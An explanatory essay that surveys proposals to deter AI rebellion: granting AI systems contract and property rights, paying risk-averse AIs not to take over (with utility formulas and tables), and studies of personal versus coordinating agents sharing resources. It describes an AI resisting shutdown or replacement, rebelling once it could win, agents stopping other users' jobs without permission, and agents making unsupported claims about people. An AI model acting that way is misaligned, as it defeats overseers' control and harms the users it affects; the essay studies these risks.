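Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law gives people and advanced AI systems reason to attack each other. An AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down quickly. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

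Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and the right would make the AI better off only by making people worse off.

One proposal is to give goal-directed AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People could then offer an AI computing time in return for, say, a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce an agreement not to destroy each other, because the injured side would not survive to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, and these would give each side a reason not to attack, since it would lose the gains from all future deals if it did.

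The conditions under which people can shut such an AI down affect its incentives to cooperate. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances conflicting rights, so an AI could have rights and still be subject to shutdown after due process. An AI that people can shut down at any time for any reason has a lower δ, and so less reason to invest in relationships with them. If they can shut it down only for breaking the rules, the threat of shutdown gives it a reason to follow those rules, just as the threat of losing help does under grim trigger.

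The main objection is that a sufficiently powerful AI might keep its contracts only until it could win a fight. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes that AI systems own their weights and the computing power they need, replies that AI systems would also want the contract to protect them from each other. That could give them a reason to keep some contract, but not necessarily one that includes people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights are not a cure-all, though they expect human labour to remain useful for longer than many people think. Even so, being useful protects people only while an AI would gain more by trading with them than by seizing what they have.

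### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill suggest making AI systems much cheaper to bargain with. An AI that values every extra dollar equally is risk-neutral. If it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. They therefore recommend training AI systems so that each extra dollar adds much less utility than the last, for example with the utility function

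u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>,

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, so owning the universe is hardly better than owning $1,000.

Suppose the AI has a probability s of succeeding if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it believes that people will pay it x dollars with probability h. Cooperating is better when

h(1 − e<sup>−0.01x</sup>) > s
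x > −100 ln(1 − s/h).

| Chance of successful rebellion (s) | Chance that people pay (h) | Offer a risk-neutral AI needs | Offer the risk-averse AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% of the universe | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill use the third case, in which $394 amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. They recommend paying much more, to allow for mistakes and because such systems may deserve it. The plan fails in the last row's case, because paying the AI secures its cooperation only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. The plan therefore suits systems that are dangerous but not yet sure of winning.

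The AI also has to believe the offer, which may be difficult because people control nearly everything it sees and developers often make false offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill propose public commitments, channels that never carry false offers, and a long record of paying. Small payments help because the AI can see that people would lose little by keeping their word.

The training can also go too far. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394. Risk aversion also discourages networking. With the utility function above, the AI would value a 2 per cent chance of $2,000 at only about $2, though the average return is $40, so it would pass up most weak ties if it had to pay for them itself. Thornley and MacAskill propose designing the AI's pay so that it takes sensible risks with its employer's money, as hedge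 funds do with cautious traders.

Researchers can train an AI on small gambles but cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on descriptions of astronomically high-stakes ones. The most successful training raised the share of cases in which it chose the safe, cooperative option from 2 per cent to about 70 per cent. This is a large improvement but still leaves far too many rebellions.

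More capable models may already have some of the risk aversion that the payment plan requires. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of a small gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, and roughly 15 per cent when the stakes reached $10 million. The plan requires far more risk aversion than this. An AI with the utility function above would swap an even chance of $10 million for about $69.

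### One agent for each person, or one for everybody?

All these methods leave open whose utility the agent should serve. Companies usually build personal agents to serve one user, which makes the agents narrow in content even if the user is kind. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when many such agents share a scarce resource. Using 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared teams of agents that each served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone.

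In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more computing jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Selfishness explains only part of the gap. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average, while Opus 5 never did. Yet the group usually completed more valuable work on nights when agents interfered in this way. An agent that leaves other users' jobs alone may let less important jobs keep using the budget.

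In another setting, assistants arranged shared meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order often did so before reading the message. Preventing it from ordering until it had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the change.

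Separate agents can serve a group well, but someone has to give them common priorities. Teams of 4 or 8 Claude agents beat the coordinator at sharing the computing budget once they had a leader who was told to put the most valuable work first. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Cleverer agents are not enough by themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that greater sophistication could help or harm a population of competing agents, depending on how much of the resource was available per agent.

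The comparison does not prove that one agent should serve everyone. The coordinator could see every user's request, so it had better information as well as a wider goal. With a single agent, someone would also have to decide how much each user's interests count, and a user who disliked the result would have no agent to object on their behalf.

An agent could instead serve its own user within rules that all the users would accept. Suppose a clinic appointment is worth 10 to an urgent patient and 2 to a routine one, and either of two patients is equally likely to be the urgent one. If their agents keep whatever they have booked, the urgent patient has the appointment half the time, and each patient gets 3 on average. If the routine patient's agent always gives way, each gets 5 on average. Before knowing who will fall ill, both patients would choose agents that give way, even if they cared only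 about their own health.

But once a patient has a routine appointment, an agent that cares only about that patient would do better to claim the case is urgent. In the meal and trip scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. The rule will help both patients only if their agents tell the truth about who is ill or the clinic can check.
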